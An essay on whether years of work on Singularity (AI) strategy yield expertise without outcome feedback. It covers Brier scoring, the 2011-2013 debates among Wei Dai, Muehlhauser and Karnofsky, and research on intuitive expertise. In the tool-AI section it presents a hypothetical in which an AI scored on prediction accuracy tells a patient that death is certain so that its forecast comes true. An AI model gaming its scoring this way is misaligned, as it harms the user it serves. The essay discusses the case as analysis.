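# Expertise in Singularity strategy: what years of experience are worth without feedback

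## What Singularity strategy is and what special authority would mean

Singularity strategy is the study of which present actions make a good outcome of the Singularity more likely. The Singularity is the hypothesised point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and rapidly transforms the world. A typical question is whether people who want a good outcome should put their limited money and talent into building a safe AI first, or into enhancing human intelligence first so that their smarter successors can build the AI.

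Someone who chooses a Singularity strategy may wait decades to learn whether the choice was right. Enhancement by embryo selection, for instance, would produce its first adult researchers about twenty-five years after it began. Even the Singularity would not fully show whether the choice was right. If people built AI first and all went well, they might only have been lucky, and nobody would see how the enhancement plan would have turned out.

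Most forecasters get outcome feedback, which means they learn whether their judgement was right by seeing what happened. Someone who forecasts rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow evening whether the forecast was right. A strategist (anyone who works on Singularity strategy at length, whatever their formal training) has had no such feedback on the central question, because the Singularity has not happened. Some strategists with years of work behind them nonetheless say that they see considerations newcomers miss. Critics reply that years of work without feedback do not produce skill.

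### The field and its names

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a singularity in technological progress in the 1950s, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay. Two organisations then turned the idea into a field of study. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SI or SIAI) in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It focused mainly on Friendly AI, the early name for a superintelligent AI that acts on humane values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005.

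FHI spent much of its first years on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that by about 2010, enhancement seemed likely to matter little over the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes, so the institute shifted its effort toward them. Bostrom had begun a book in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

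*So You Want to Save the World* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, is a good guide to what the field covered at the time. It lists open problems in three groups, which are safe designs for AI, safe goals for AI, and strategy. Under strategy, Muehlhauser asked how to predict technological change, which technologies to speed up relative to others, whether to aim for Friendly AI or for an "Oracle" that only answers questions, and how to deal with governments and the public. Some questions were about timing, such as whether ten years of research would achieve more if the first seven went into raising money and recruiting people. None of these strategy questions is a problem in computer science, and no university degree prepares anyone to answer them.

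The label did not last. MIRI (2013) attributed its own change of name to branding. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to stop using the word to avoid confusion. The word had other drawbacks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an early follower recalls taking the institute's ideas seriously but feeling embarrassed to mention the institute.

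The term "AI strategy" replaced "Singularity strategy". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects definitions of AI strategy and related terms. The broadest defines AI strategy as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, which is close to the old definition. A narrower one limits it to big-picture policy questions, such as whether control of AI should be concentrated or widely spread. "AI governance" is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that could help with the transition. FHI opened a strategic AI research centre in 2016 and a governance programme in 2017. The programme became an independent organisation in 2021, and FHI closed in 2024.

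These questions have moved closer to government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for a superintelligence strategy modeled on the nuclear strategies that states once developed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that keeping AI true to human intentions is only one of the challenges to prepare for, since AI that can do research might compress decades of technological change into years or months. People are still answering such questions before the event has happened.

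### Knowledge, accuracy and deference

People who argue about the worth of experience in this field often run three claims together. The first is that experienced strategists know more of the relevant considerations than newcomers do. The second is that their judgements are more often right. The third is that others should defer to them, which means adopting their views, or moving towards them, because experienced strategists hold those views.

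The knowledge claim matters because a single consideration can change what people should do. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* uses the suddenness of AI progress as an example. If progress comes in a jump, only a few actors are likely to hold high stakes, and most of the value of governance lies in influencing them. FHI's researchers used the term "crucial consideration" for one that radically changes the expected value of a course of action, and Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down.

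Yet a person who knows more considerations can judge worse, because each new consideration may reverse the conclusion. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to publicise the dangers of AI. A newcomer knows that publicity draws researchers into safety work, and recommends it. A strategist knows this too, but also knows that publicity draws in people who want to build powerful AI quickly, and recommends silence. If those people would have come anyway for the money, and neither adviser has thought of this, then the newcomer's recommendation is the right one, though by luck.

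Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political events from specialists of various kinds. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many of them did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, some of which merely extended the existing trend. The specialists surely knew more about their countries than a trend line shows, but they did not turn that knowledge into better forecasts.

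Accuracy can also fail to justify deference. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters". They were far more accurate than the average volunteer. But according to Kokotajlo, the project's pooled forecast, a weighted combination of many people's answers, did at least as well as the best of them. Someone who could read the pooled forecast therefore didn't need to defer to any one superforecaster.

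Often no pooled figure exists, and the outsider has to work out who is accurate. If two strategists have equal experience and equal confidence, but one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, an outsider who cannot tell them apart and follows one at random will be right 65 percent of the time. If the outsider's own judgement is right 70 percent of the time, deferring makes things worse, even though one of the strategists is better than the outsider. Recommendations also rest on values, so a strategist may be right about what each plan would lead to and still weigh a risk to people now alive against a benefit to later generations in a way that the outsider rejects.

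In this debate, a person has special authority if others have reason to accept their judgement beyond the arguments they can check themselves. If a strategist points out an overlooked consideration and the listener can see that it is sound, the listener isn't relying on authority, because a stranger could have made the same argument. Authority matters when the strategist can't give the full argument, for example because they have weighed twenty considerations against each other and can't spell out how. Deference can also be partial. An outsider who thought a plan had a 20 percent chance of working, and moved to 50 only because a strategist said 80, has deferred halfway.

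### Scoring a judgement

Accuracy is the claim that can be tested with numbers, if there is a track record of judgements that were fixed before the outcome was known and then checked against it. When judgements aren't fixed in advance, people remember their hits, forget their misses and read vague statements generously.

The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

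| Forecast probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Forecasters who exaggerate should expect a worse score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, the expected score (lower is better) is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 1.0 to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30.

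A score means little without a comparison, and the natural one is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in general. In Brier's example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best to say 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.21. The actual forecaster did better, scoring 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because the original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain.) The comparison matters most for rare events. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a person who says 0.01 every time will score about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no insight. For the Singularity, the base rate is disputed. There are no earlier Singularities to count, so forecasters have to use their judgement to choose a looser class, such as past technological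 revolutions.

A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 80 percent of the events they give an 80 percent chance occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, since rain came more often when they gave it a higher probability. But it rained after only about half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more. They were overconfident about rain, and could have corrected this by adjusting the probabilities they gave. Good calibration alone is not enough, because someone who always forecasts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day.

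Track records deserve attention because they tend to persist, which they would not do if they were due to luck. Kokotajlo reports that in the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their rank. But the questions mostly concerned political events between a month and a year ahead, and Kokotajlo notes that such events seem much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years out.

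### Which evidence bears on which claim

Researchers can test the knowledge claim without waiting for the Singularity. They can ask strategists and intelligent newcomers the same question, compare the considerations each group lists, and see whether the newcomers accept the strategists' additional considerations as relevant once they hear them. Published arguments and records of debates can serve the same purpose, though less neatly. This evidence would not show that the strategists' judgments are accurate, since a long list may contain errors and the person who made it may weigh the items badly.

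The best evidence of a strategist's accuracy would be a track record on Singularity strategy itself, but a useful one is unlikely ever to exist because the Singularity would supply only one outcome. Suppose one strategist had put 90 percent on a good result and another 60 percent. A good result would favour the first by 0.9 to 0.6, or three to two, which is about as much evidence as one dry day provides for comparing two weather forecasters. It would be even weaker evidence of whose recommendations were better, because the plans that nobody tried would have no outcomes to compare.

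So the evidence on accuracy has to come from related areas: forecasts of AI progress over a few years, long-range forecasts on other subjects, studies of which professions build skill through practice, and earlier strategists who also had no outcomes to learn from. Each needs a further argument that its findings also apply to Singularity strategy. Recollections of having been right are weaker evidence. Sandberg writes that FHI took the prospect of transformative AI seriously when most mainstream thinkers did not see the field as moving fast, and that later progress partly vindicated this. That is true, and outsiders should give the institute some credit. But Sandberg is a former member who chose the example, in a history that Sandberg admits is not unbiased, and the view that a topic deserves study doesn't include a probability that anyone could score.

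The deference claim needs evidence about the outsider's position as well as the strategist's. We need to know whether outsiders can identify the more accurate strategists before the outcome is known, and whether a base rate or a pooled forecast would serve them just as well. We also need to know how far the strategists agree with one another and whether they reached their views independently. There is some evidence about agreement among AI experts, a related group. FHI helped to establish the practice of surveying them about the future of their field, and Sandberg says the main finding is that there is little consensus and good reason to doubt that either the individual answers or their average are accurate forecasts.

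## The 2011 to 2013 debate over who could do Singularity strategy

Between 2011 and 2013, a few people argued publicly over whether newcomers could do useful work on Singularity strategy, mostly on an online forum that both supporters and critics of the Singularity Institute read. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, thought a good strategist needed to read a great deal and spend months talking with people already in the field. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work in cryptography, had written about these questions for years without joining the institute, and thought it was wrong to discourage outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, joined the debate in 2012 with a long criticism of the institute.

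### AI first or intelligence enhancement first

In 2011 Wei Dai was surprised that people so interested in the Singularity had hardly discussed which way to push the future. Dai compared building a Friendly AI first with enhancing human intelligence first. In one version of the enhancement plan, people would use cloning or embryo selection to raise many more children of John von Neumann's ability, try to hold back AI until those children grew up, and leave the problem to them. In other versions, people would enhance living adults with drugs or surgery, or copy human brains into software and improve the copies.

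The choice depends heavily on how hard Friendly AI is. If it takes at least ten people with IQs of 200, today's researchers have little reason to try. It also depends on the risk that a team aiming for Friendly AI builds an unfriendly one by accident, or helps somebody else build one. Wei Dai thought this risk rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases, presumably because less able people can't build a superintelligence and very able people would either get it right or know to stop.

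Wei Dai leaned towards enhancing human intelligence, arguing that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI, and some level below which they can't build an unfriendly one. Humans seem at best barely above the level for unfriendly AI. It would be a surprising coincidence if Friendly AI required no more intelligence, so humans are probably not yet smart enough to build it. One reader objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, which let the same species invent both windmills and space shuttles. Wei Dai answered that time is limited, because if AI took more than a century, enhanced humans or brain emulations would probably arrive first whatever anyone chose.

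Yudkowsky had defended pursuing AI before human enhancement in an earlier paper, by analogy with aviation, where it may be easier to build a 747 than to inflate a bird to the same size. He argued that if AI is much harder than enhancement, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because enhanced people will come first anyway. If AI is easier, waiting for them could be fatal. Wei Dai replied that this argument leaves out the case where unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder. In that case, work on Friendly AI takes money and talent from enhancement, and some of its results help whoever is building unfriendly AI.

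Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how likely each case is. Yudkowsky did not claim to be very confident about that, and other people's intuitions varied. Justin Shovelain, another participant in these discussions, had shown a draft arguing for enhancement first to about two dozen people, and most of them agreed or nearly agreed. Some people who replied to Wei Dai thought that unfriendly AI would arrive within a few decades, too soon for smarter humans to help.

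Wei Dai's explanation was that nobody has good formal tools for handling uncertainty about the implications of what we already know, or about philosophical questions that no experiment can settle. Wei Dai thought people could improve their intuition a little by studying the history of AI and philosophy or by practising how to counter known biases, but did not expect this to close such wide gaps. If trained intuition is the best method available, the value of a strategist's experience depends on how well it has trained their intuition.

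### Karnofsky's criticism and the institute's reply

Karnofsky had begun questioning the institute's supporters before he wrote about it at length. In a 2011 conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told him that Moshe Looks, the lead developer of general AI at Google, had spoken in support of Yudkowsky at a conference. Looks had told AI developers there that they should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Testimony from someone with Looks's qualifications deserves some weight. But Tallinn also said that it was hard to judge the value of safety tools such as "tripwires", which would shut down an AI that behaved unexpectedly, because nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly the issue.

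*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky had long given its staff the benefit of the doubt, because although their argument seemed to skip important steps, the reason could easily have been Karnofsky's own weaker grasp of the subject. After many conversations with supporters and other informed people, Karnofsky decided that these objections were sound enough to count, and that supporters had been wrong to dismiss them as "layman's misunderstandings".

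Karnofsky also saw little basis for the belief, common among staff and supporters, that they were more rational than other people. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and disagreed with very little in them, but pointed out that a person can write well about basketball without being able to play. Better evidence would be success that outsiders can recognise, such as profitable companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations, and the institute had little of it. It had also passed up chances to test itself, for example by developing a harmless invention that people would pay for. Karnofsky thought the belief was already doing damage, because when others rejected the institute's arguments, its supporters could blame those people's reasoning instead of examining their own.

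Karnofsky's deeper worry was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute designed an AI that it believed to be Friendly and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety. In support, he quoted a comment by Wei Dai that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still find that a proof of security was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Cryptographers can at least learn from a broken scheme and try again.

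Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, wrote that the institute's staff were probably more rational than most people, but conceded that they had often overestimated their own rationality, Muehlhauser included. Its leaders had also at times been "pretty irrational" about running the organisation. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but argued that a thirty-year forecast doesn't provide quick feedback and that inventing products to sell would be a distraction. Muehlhauser responded to the criticism about missing achievements by arguing that rationality predicts success only weakly, because money, intelligence and a capacity for hard work matter too.

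Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of unusually rational groups achieve something impressive, and 20 percent of ordinary groups do. Then 70 percent of the rational groups and 80 percent of the ordinary ones achieve nothing impressive, so a lack of achievements is very weak evidence about which kind a group is. If the figures were 80 and 20 percent instead, a lack of achievements would cut the odds that a group was unusually rational to a quarter of their earlier value.

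Karnofsky replied that rationality strongly predicts success among people with a good education and enough to live on. Muehlhauser answered that the studies showing a weak link between rationality and success had looked at privileged Westerners. If Muehlhauser was right, the institute's thin record was only weak evidence against it. But donors would also have lost the most obvious way to confirm that its staff had unusually good judgement, and would have needed another reason to defer to them.

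### How much a strategist has to know

Later in 2012, Wei Dai asked Muehlhauser why the institute had not attracted or produced any good strategists. Wei Dai had heard that people there had written a lot about strategy but could not get it into publishable form, and that many of them felt the work was "bogged down". Muehlhauser accepted that description. The institute had plenty of notes and half-finished models, but two of the most knowledgeable researchers had become unavailable, and the basics had not yet been explained well enough for anyone to build on them in public. Muehlhauser expected this to improve because Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* and the institute had begun to hire part-time researchers.

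But Muehlhauser's main answer was that strategists need to know so many subjects. His list included technological forecasting, narrow AI (systems for one kind of task), general AI, the open problems of Friendly AI, computer science, mathematics, the physical sciences, economics and the philosophy of science. It also included value theory (the study of what is good) and anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe the evidence).

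Many of these subjects are clearly relevant. For example, someone choosing between AI and enhancement needs to know something about genetics, computing and the economics of research. But Muehlhauser did not show that people who knew more of these subjects made better recommendations.

Wei Dai suggested that the institute should recruit "hero strategists" as eagerly as it recruited "hero mathematicians". Muehlhauser replied that calls for strategists brought in a flood of people who had thought about the subject for a month, had read fewer than 100 pages, and were sure they could contribute. Staff spent time trying to steer them towards something more useful, then gave up. A mathematician could quickly prove useful by making a good comment on a written problem. A potential strategist had to read 500 pages and talk regularly with staff at the institute or FHI for months before anyone could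 tell whether they would be useful.

This is fairly good evidence that experienced strategists know of more considerations than newcomers do. Muehlhauser had dealt with many newcomers and had no obvious reason to turn away useful ones, since the institute was short of people. It is weaker evidence that the strategists' judgement was better, because they decided which newcomers were useful. A newcomer with a good objection might look to them much like one who hadn't understood the subject, and some of the institute's supporters had treated Karnofsky's objections that way. Months of conversation may also favour people who come to share the staff's opinions.

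The process did not exclude everyone who disagreed, though. Muehlhauser counted Wei Dai among the few strategists worth reading, along with Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist. Both had worked mainly in mathematics and computing, so neither had professional training in most of the subjects on Muehlhauser's list.

### Weighing considerations by intuition

Wei Dai also asked how the institute would turn a long list of considerations into a recommendation. The considerations differ greatly in kind, and Wei Dai knew no way to weigh them on a single scale except by intuition, which seemed especially unreliable on this subject.

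Muehlhauser said that strategists could put the known arguments into a probability tree, a diagram that combines the chances of successive events, but doubted that filling one with made-up numbers would help much. Muehlhauser thought the field was still at the qualitative stage that normally comes before a quantitative one, though some smaller problems were ready for numbers. For instance, researchers could use economic models of past leaps in problem-solving ability to estimate how fast a self-improving AI would advance, or forecast when AI would arrive by collecting data on how quickly technologies improve.

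Wei Dai doubted that the harder problems would ever follow, at least before the Singularity. His example was a small team building a Friendly AI in secret and with limited time. Careful proofs often fail in cryptography, so there must be a limit to how confident the team can reasonably be that its design is safe. Anyone deciding whether to start such a project would want to know that limit, but Wei Dai saw no way to work it out other than to "make it up". That problem alone might take a team several years, while Muehlhauser hoped to finish a whole online reference work on AI risk in about two.

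Muehlhauser replied that any recommendations would be provisional and would favour actions that also provide information, such as doing some Friendly AI research partly to learn how hard it is. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it also suggests that the strategists' years of study had not settled some of the most important questions.

### Arguments nobody had written down

In April 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, explained in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* how it would spend its research budget (MIRI, 2013). It said that more good strategic research would be valuable but was "difficult to purchase", because very few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability. Others struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. One researcher, Carl Shulman, would spend nearly the whole year on strategy, but MIRI planned to spend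 most of the money on mathematical problems in Friendly AI, a priority it later changed.

MIRI chose mathematics partly because it attracts academics more easily. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of MIRI's assumptions about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on one draft result within hours of it appearing online. Mathematicians can also find mistakes in such work quickly, so MIRI was moving towards research in which its staff could learn whether they were right.

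Wei Dai thought MIRI was neglecting strategy, and he and Muehlhauser argued again. Muehlhauser said that strategy meetings at MIRI very quickly reached arguments that people such as Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He thought Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had already found most of the easier insights, and that even Bostrom's book, after years of work, might contain nothing new to insiders.

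Wei Dai pointed out that an outsider could still produce strategic ideas fairly easily, as Wei Dai had done in forum posts that readers liked. Muehlhauser had the impression that insiders had already considered most of those ideas, though only they could confirm this. If so, this gives some support to both sides. The insiders' considerations were probably not just the quirks of one small group, since an outsider had come up with many of them, and had done so without attending MIRI's meetings. However, Muehlhauser doubted that many other people could do this, and Wei Dai was not a newcomer.

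Wei Dai thought it was crazy for so much of the thinking to exist only in a few people's heads. Outsiders couldn't check unwritten arguments, so these weren't a good guide even for MIRI's own decisions. To help, newcomers only needed to catch up with what was public, not with everything the insiders knew. Another participant added that the public would benefit if someone rediscovered and wrote up even 5 percent of the insiders' knowledge.

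Muehlhauser agreed about the problem and described several failed attempts to solve it. He said that offering Yudkowsky and Shulman more money would not have made them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed, except when Muehlhauser did the writing. He also agreed that outsiders could contribute in some places without rediscovering everything first, for instance by collecting data on the economics of self-improving AI.

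So much remained unwritten because there was a lot to write, other projects often seemed more valuable, and some people did not want to publish half-finished reasoning under their own names. That last reason is understandable, but if strategists consider an argument too unfinished to publish, outsiders should hesitate to defer to a conclusion that rests on it.

Some of the backlog got into print. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers written for journals, including one by Shulman and Bostrom on embryo selection for intelligence, and four chapters in an academic book about the Singularity. Writing up the technical work was also a problem. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky tells Karnofsky that the next job is describing a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on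 Facebook.

### Tool AI and grey goo

Muehlhauser also argued for experience on the grounds that people who work on the details of a technology notice things that others miss. One example was "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them. Muehlhauser said that people who work out what it would take to build such machines find that grey goo is probably easier to avoid than some other dangers of nanotechnology, and so put their effort into those instead. People who haven't studied the details may think grey goo is the greatest danger.

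Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who had made the danger famous in the 1980s, later came to a similar view. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so nobody was likely to release such machines by accident. This is a good example of detailed work changing a strategic conclusion. They also published their reasoning, so other people could check it.

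Muehlhauser's other example was tool AI, which Karnofsky had proposed in the 2012 criticism. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver. The driver then decides whether to follow it. An "agent" AI would carry out the best plan itself. Karnofsky thought tools would be much safer and complained that the institute had ignored them.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what such a program would have to calculate. It couldn't examine every possible plan, so it would need shortcuts, and these would affect which plans it found. Its users often couldn't check the reasoning behind a plan. The programmers would also have to choose how to score its answers, and the choice could go badly wrong. For example, they might reward answers that lead users to predict correctly what will happen. A patient could then ask how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible,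 and the program could answer that death is certain and close. If the patient gives up and dies, the answer scores well because the prediction came true. It also meets the patient's request, since the disease is gone at no expense.

This shows that a tool could be dangerous in ways that aren't apparent from its simple description. But seeing this may not have required an experienced strategist, because Yudkowsky took the example of the patient from a reader's comment. The idea of tool AI also came from an outsider, a critic from a charity evaluator. Yudkowsky defended the institute's failure to discuss it by listing well-known AI researchers and writers who had not seen it as the obvious solution either, and Muehlhauser repeated the list. This is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it also means that the critic had raised an option that many people with far more experience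 had not put forward.

Later events have not fully settled who was right about tools. West (2023) asked in *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* whether people could now judge the two sides, and quoted Karnofsky's claim that tools should be "our default picture" of general AI. One respondent thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become more general than Karnofsky expected while hardly acting as agents. Another thought development was clearly heading towards agents. Companies have since built many agents, which counts against Karnofsky's default picture but doesn't show whether tools would have been safer. Nobody can score the 2012 claim, because it had no probability or date.

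Even if both of Muehlhauser's examples succeed, they are evidence only for the value of technical work, and he used them to defend MIRI's move into mathematical research. Someone who has tried to design a machine may well understand its dangers better, but it doesn't follow that years of discussing strategy have the same effect.

### The enhancement question again

The one practical result of the 2013 argument was that Muehlhauser agreed to try posting rougher work. He began with the question Wei Dai had raised two years earlier, whether to pursue intelligence enhancement before AI. His post listed five considerations, with a quick judgement of each.

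| Consideration | Muehlhauser's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 can build Friendly AI | Doubtful. People with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably do it in 50 to 150 years if nobody were racing to build unfriendly AI |
| Friendly AI researchers might keep enhancement technology for themselves | Very hard to arrange |
| Enhancement would speed up economic growth and science in general | The most important consideration, and probably a reason against |
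| Enhanced people might see the dangers of AI more clearly | Probably not a large effect |
| Enhancement might make understanding matter more, relative to computing power, in AI development | True, but too small to matter |

Muehlhauser leaned against enhancement, mainly because by speeding up growth it might bring AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. But it wasn't obvious that growth was bad, and he held this view only tentatively. One reader had come to a similar view around the 2012 election and voted accordingly, but after another year of thought had "no clue" whether growth was good or bad for the far future. Some of Muehlhauser's colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of the post. These people knew much the same considerations but weighed them differently.

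Readers also found a mistake in Muehlhauser's argument about whether higher IQ brings better judgement. He had cited an article as evidence that atheism becomes more common as IQ rises above 140, but the article only compared eminent scientists with other scientists. The mistake did not change the conclusion.

### When knowing more considerations helps

The effect of growth may be what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, since it can turn enhancement from a good plan into a bad one. Bostrom has illustrated the idea with voting. You might decide to vote because you want the better candidate to win, then decide to stay at home because a single vote almost never changes the result. Then you realise that if your vote did change the result, it would affect millions of people, so perhaps you should vote after all. At each step you know more than before, but you can't tell whether the next step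 will reverse your decision again.

The same thing can happen when considerations simply add up. Suppose that exactly four considerations bear on a plan, worth +10, −14, +6 and −5. The total is −3, so the plan is bad. Someone who learns the four in that order has running totals of +10, −4, +2 and −3. They would correctly reject the plan after learning the first two, but wrongly recommend it after learning the third.

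This does not depend on the order. Of the four possible sets of three considerations, only two give the right answer. Sets of one or two considerations also give the right answer half the time. In this example, learning more doesn't improve a person's chances of being right until they know all four.

Now suppose the four considerations are worth +10, −4, +2 and −1, for a total of +7. The +10 consideration outweighs the other three combined, and the chance of being right rises steadily as a person learns more.

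| Considerations known | Right answers with +10, −14, +6, −5 | Right answers with +10, −4, +2, −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

So knowing more helps when the undiscovered considerations are small compared with the known ones. It also helps on average over many questions, even if it sometimes hurts on a particular one. Suppose that each question has *n* considerations, whose values are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Someone who knows *k* of them and weighs them correctly will get the sign of the total right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√(*k*/*n*))/π. With four considerations, this probability is 67 percent for someone who knows one, 75 percent for two, 83 percent for three and 100 percent for all four. On these assumptions, Muehlhauser was right that knowledge is valuable, and the example with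 −3 is an unlucky case.

The formula assumes that people weigh each consideration correctly, which Wei Dai doubted. If their errors are typically as large as the values themselves, a strategist who knows all four considerations is right 75 percent of the time, and a newcomer who knows two is right 67 percent. If there are also twenty considerations rather than four, and the strategist knows eight and the newcomer four, the figures fall to about 65 and 60 percent. The strategist's lead could also disappear if most of the extra considerations favoured a plan the strategist already liked. Practice could increase the lead by making the strategist's weighing more accurate, but only if the strategist could find out which weights were wrong.

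## Studies of when experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. It draws on professions in which people soon find out which of their judgements were wrong, and on others in which they rarely do. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had spent much of his showing how well experts use it.

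### Firefighters, nurses and army interviewers

Klein belonged to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most thought of only one. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, imagine carrying out the obvious response, and change it only if something seemed likely to go wrong.

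Other researchers studied nurses who cared for very sick newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By asking them about particular cases, the researchers drew up a list of signs of infection. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. So a strategist's judgement may be good even if they can't fully explain it.

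Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, began with less impressive experts. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

Formulas often beat people at such tasks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found that simple statistical formulas predicted more accurately than clinicians in almost every one. By 2000 another team had collected 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference.

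Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen or which action will work. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn them. A share price probably shows no usable sign of where it will go next, because traders would already have acted on any such sign. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as share prices, based on Tetlock's studies of political experts.

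Cues can be reliable without making the outcome certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets pay off over time, so players can learn to recognize them.

### Confidence and mixed skill

Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A skilled intuition and a mistaken one feel the same to the person who has them. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective universities.

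People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone far too sure. A small group of strategists who have discussed the same arguments for years is particularly at risk, because their views will be consistent whether or not they are right.

Professionals tend to be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein called "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Auditors may check accounts well but be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at predicting which companies will do well but not at judging whether their shares are underpriced.

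Professionals and observers cannot easily tell where a professional's skill ends. Kahneman worried most about people who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. Someone who designs AI systems well could make this mistake about strategy, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda has warned against treating research skill as strategic skill.

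### Experts who know much and predict badly

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. The review found good performance by livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance by stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

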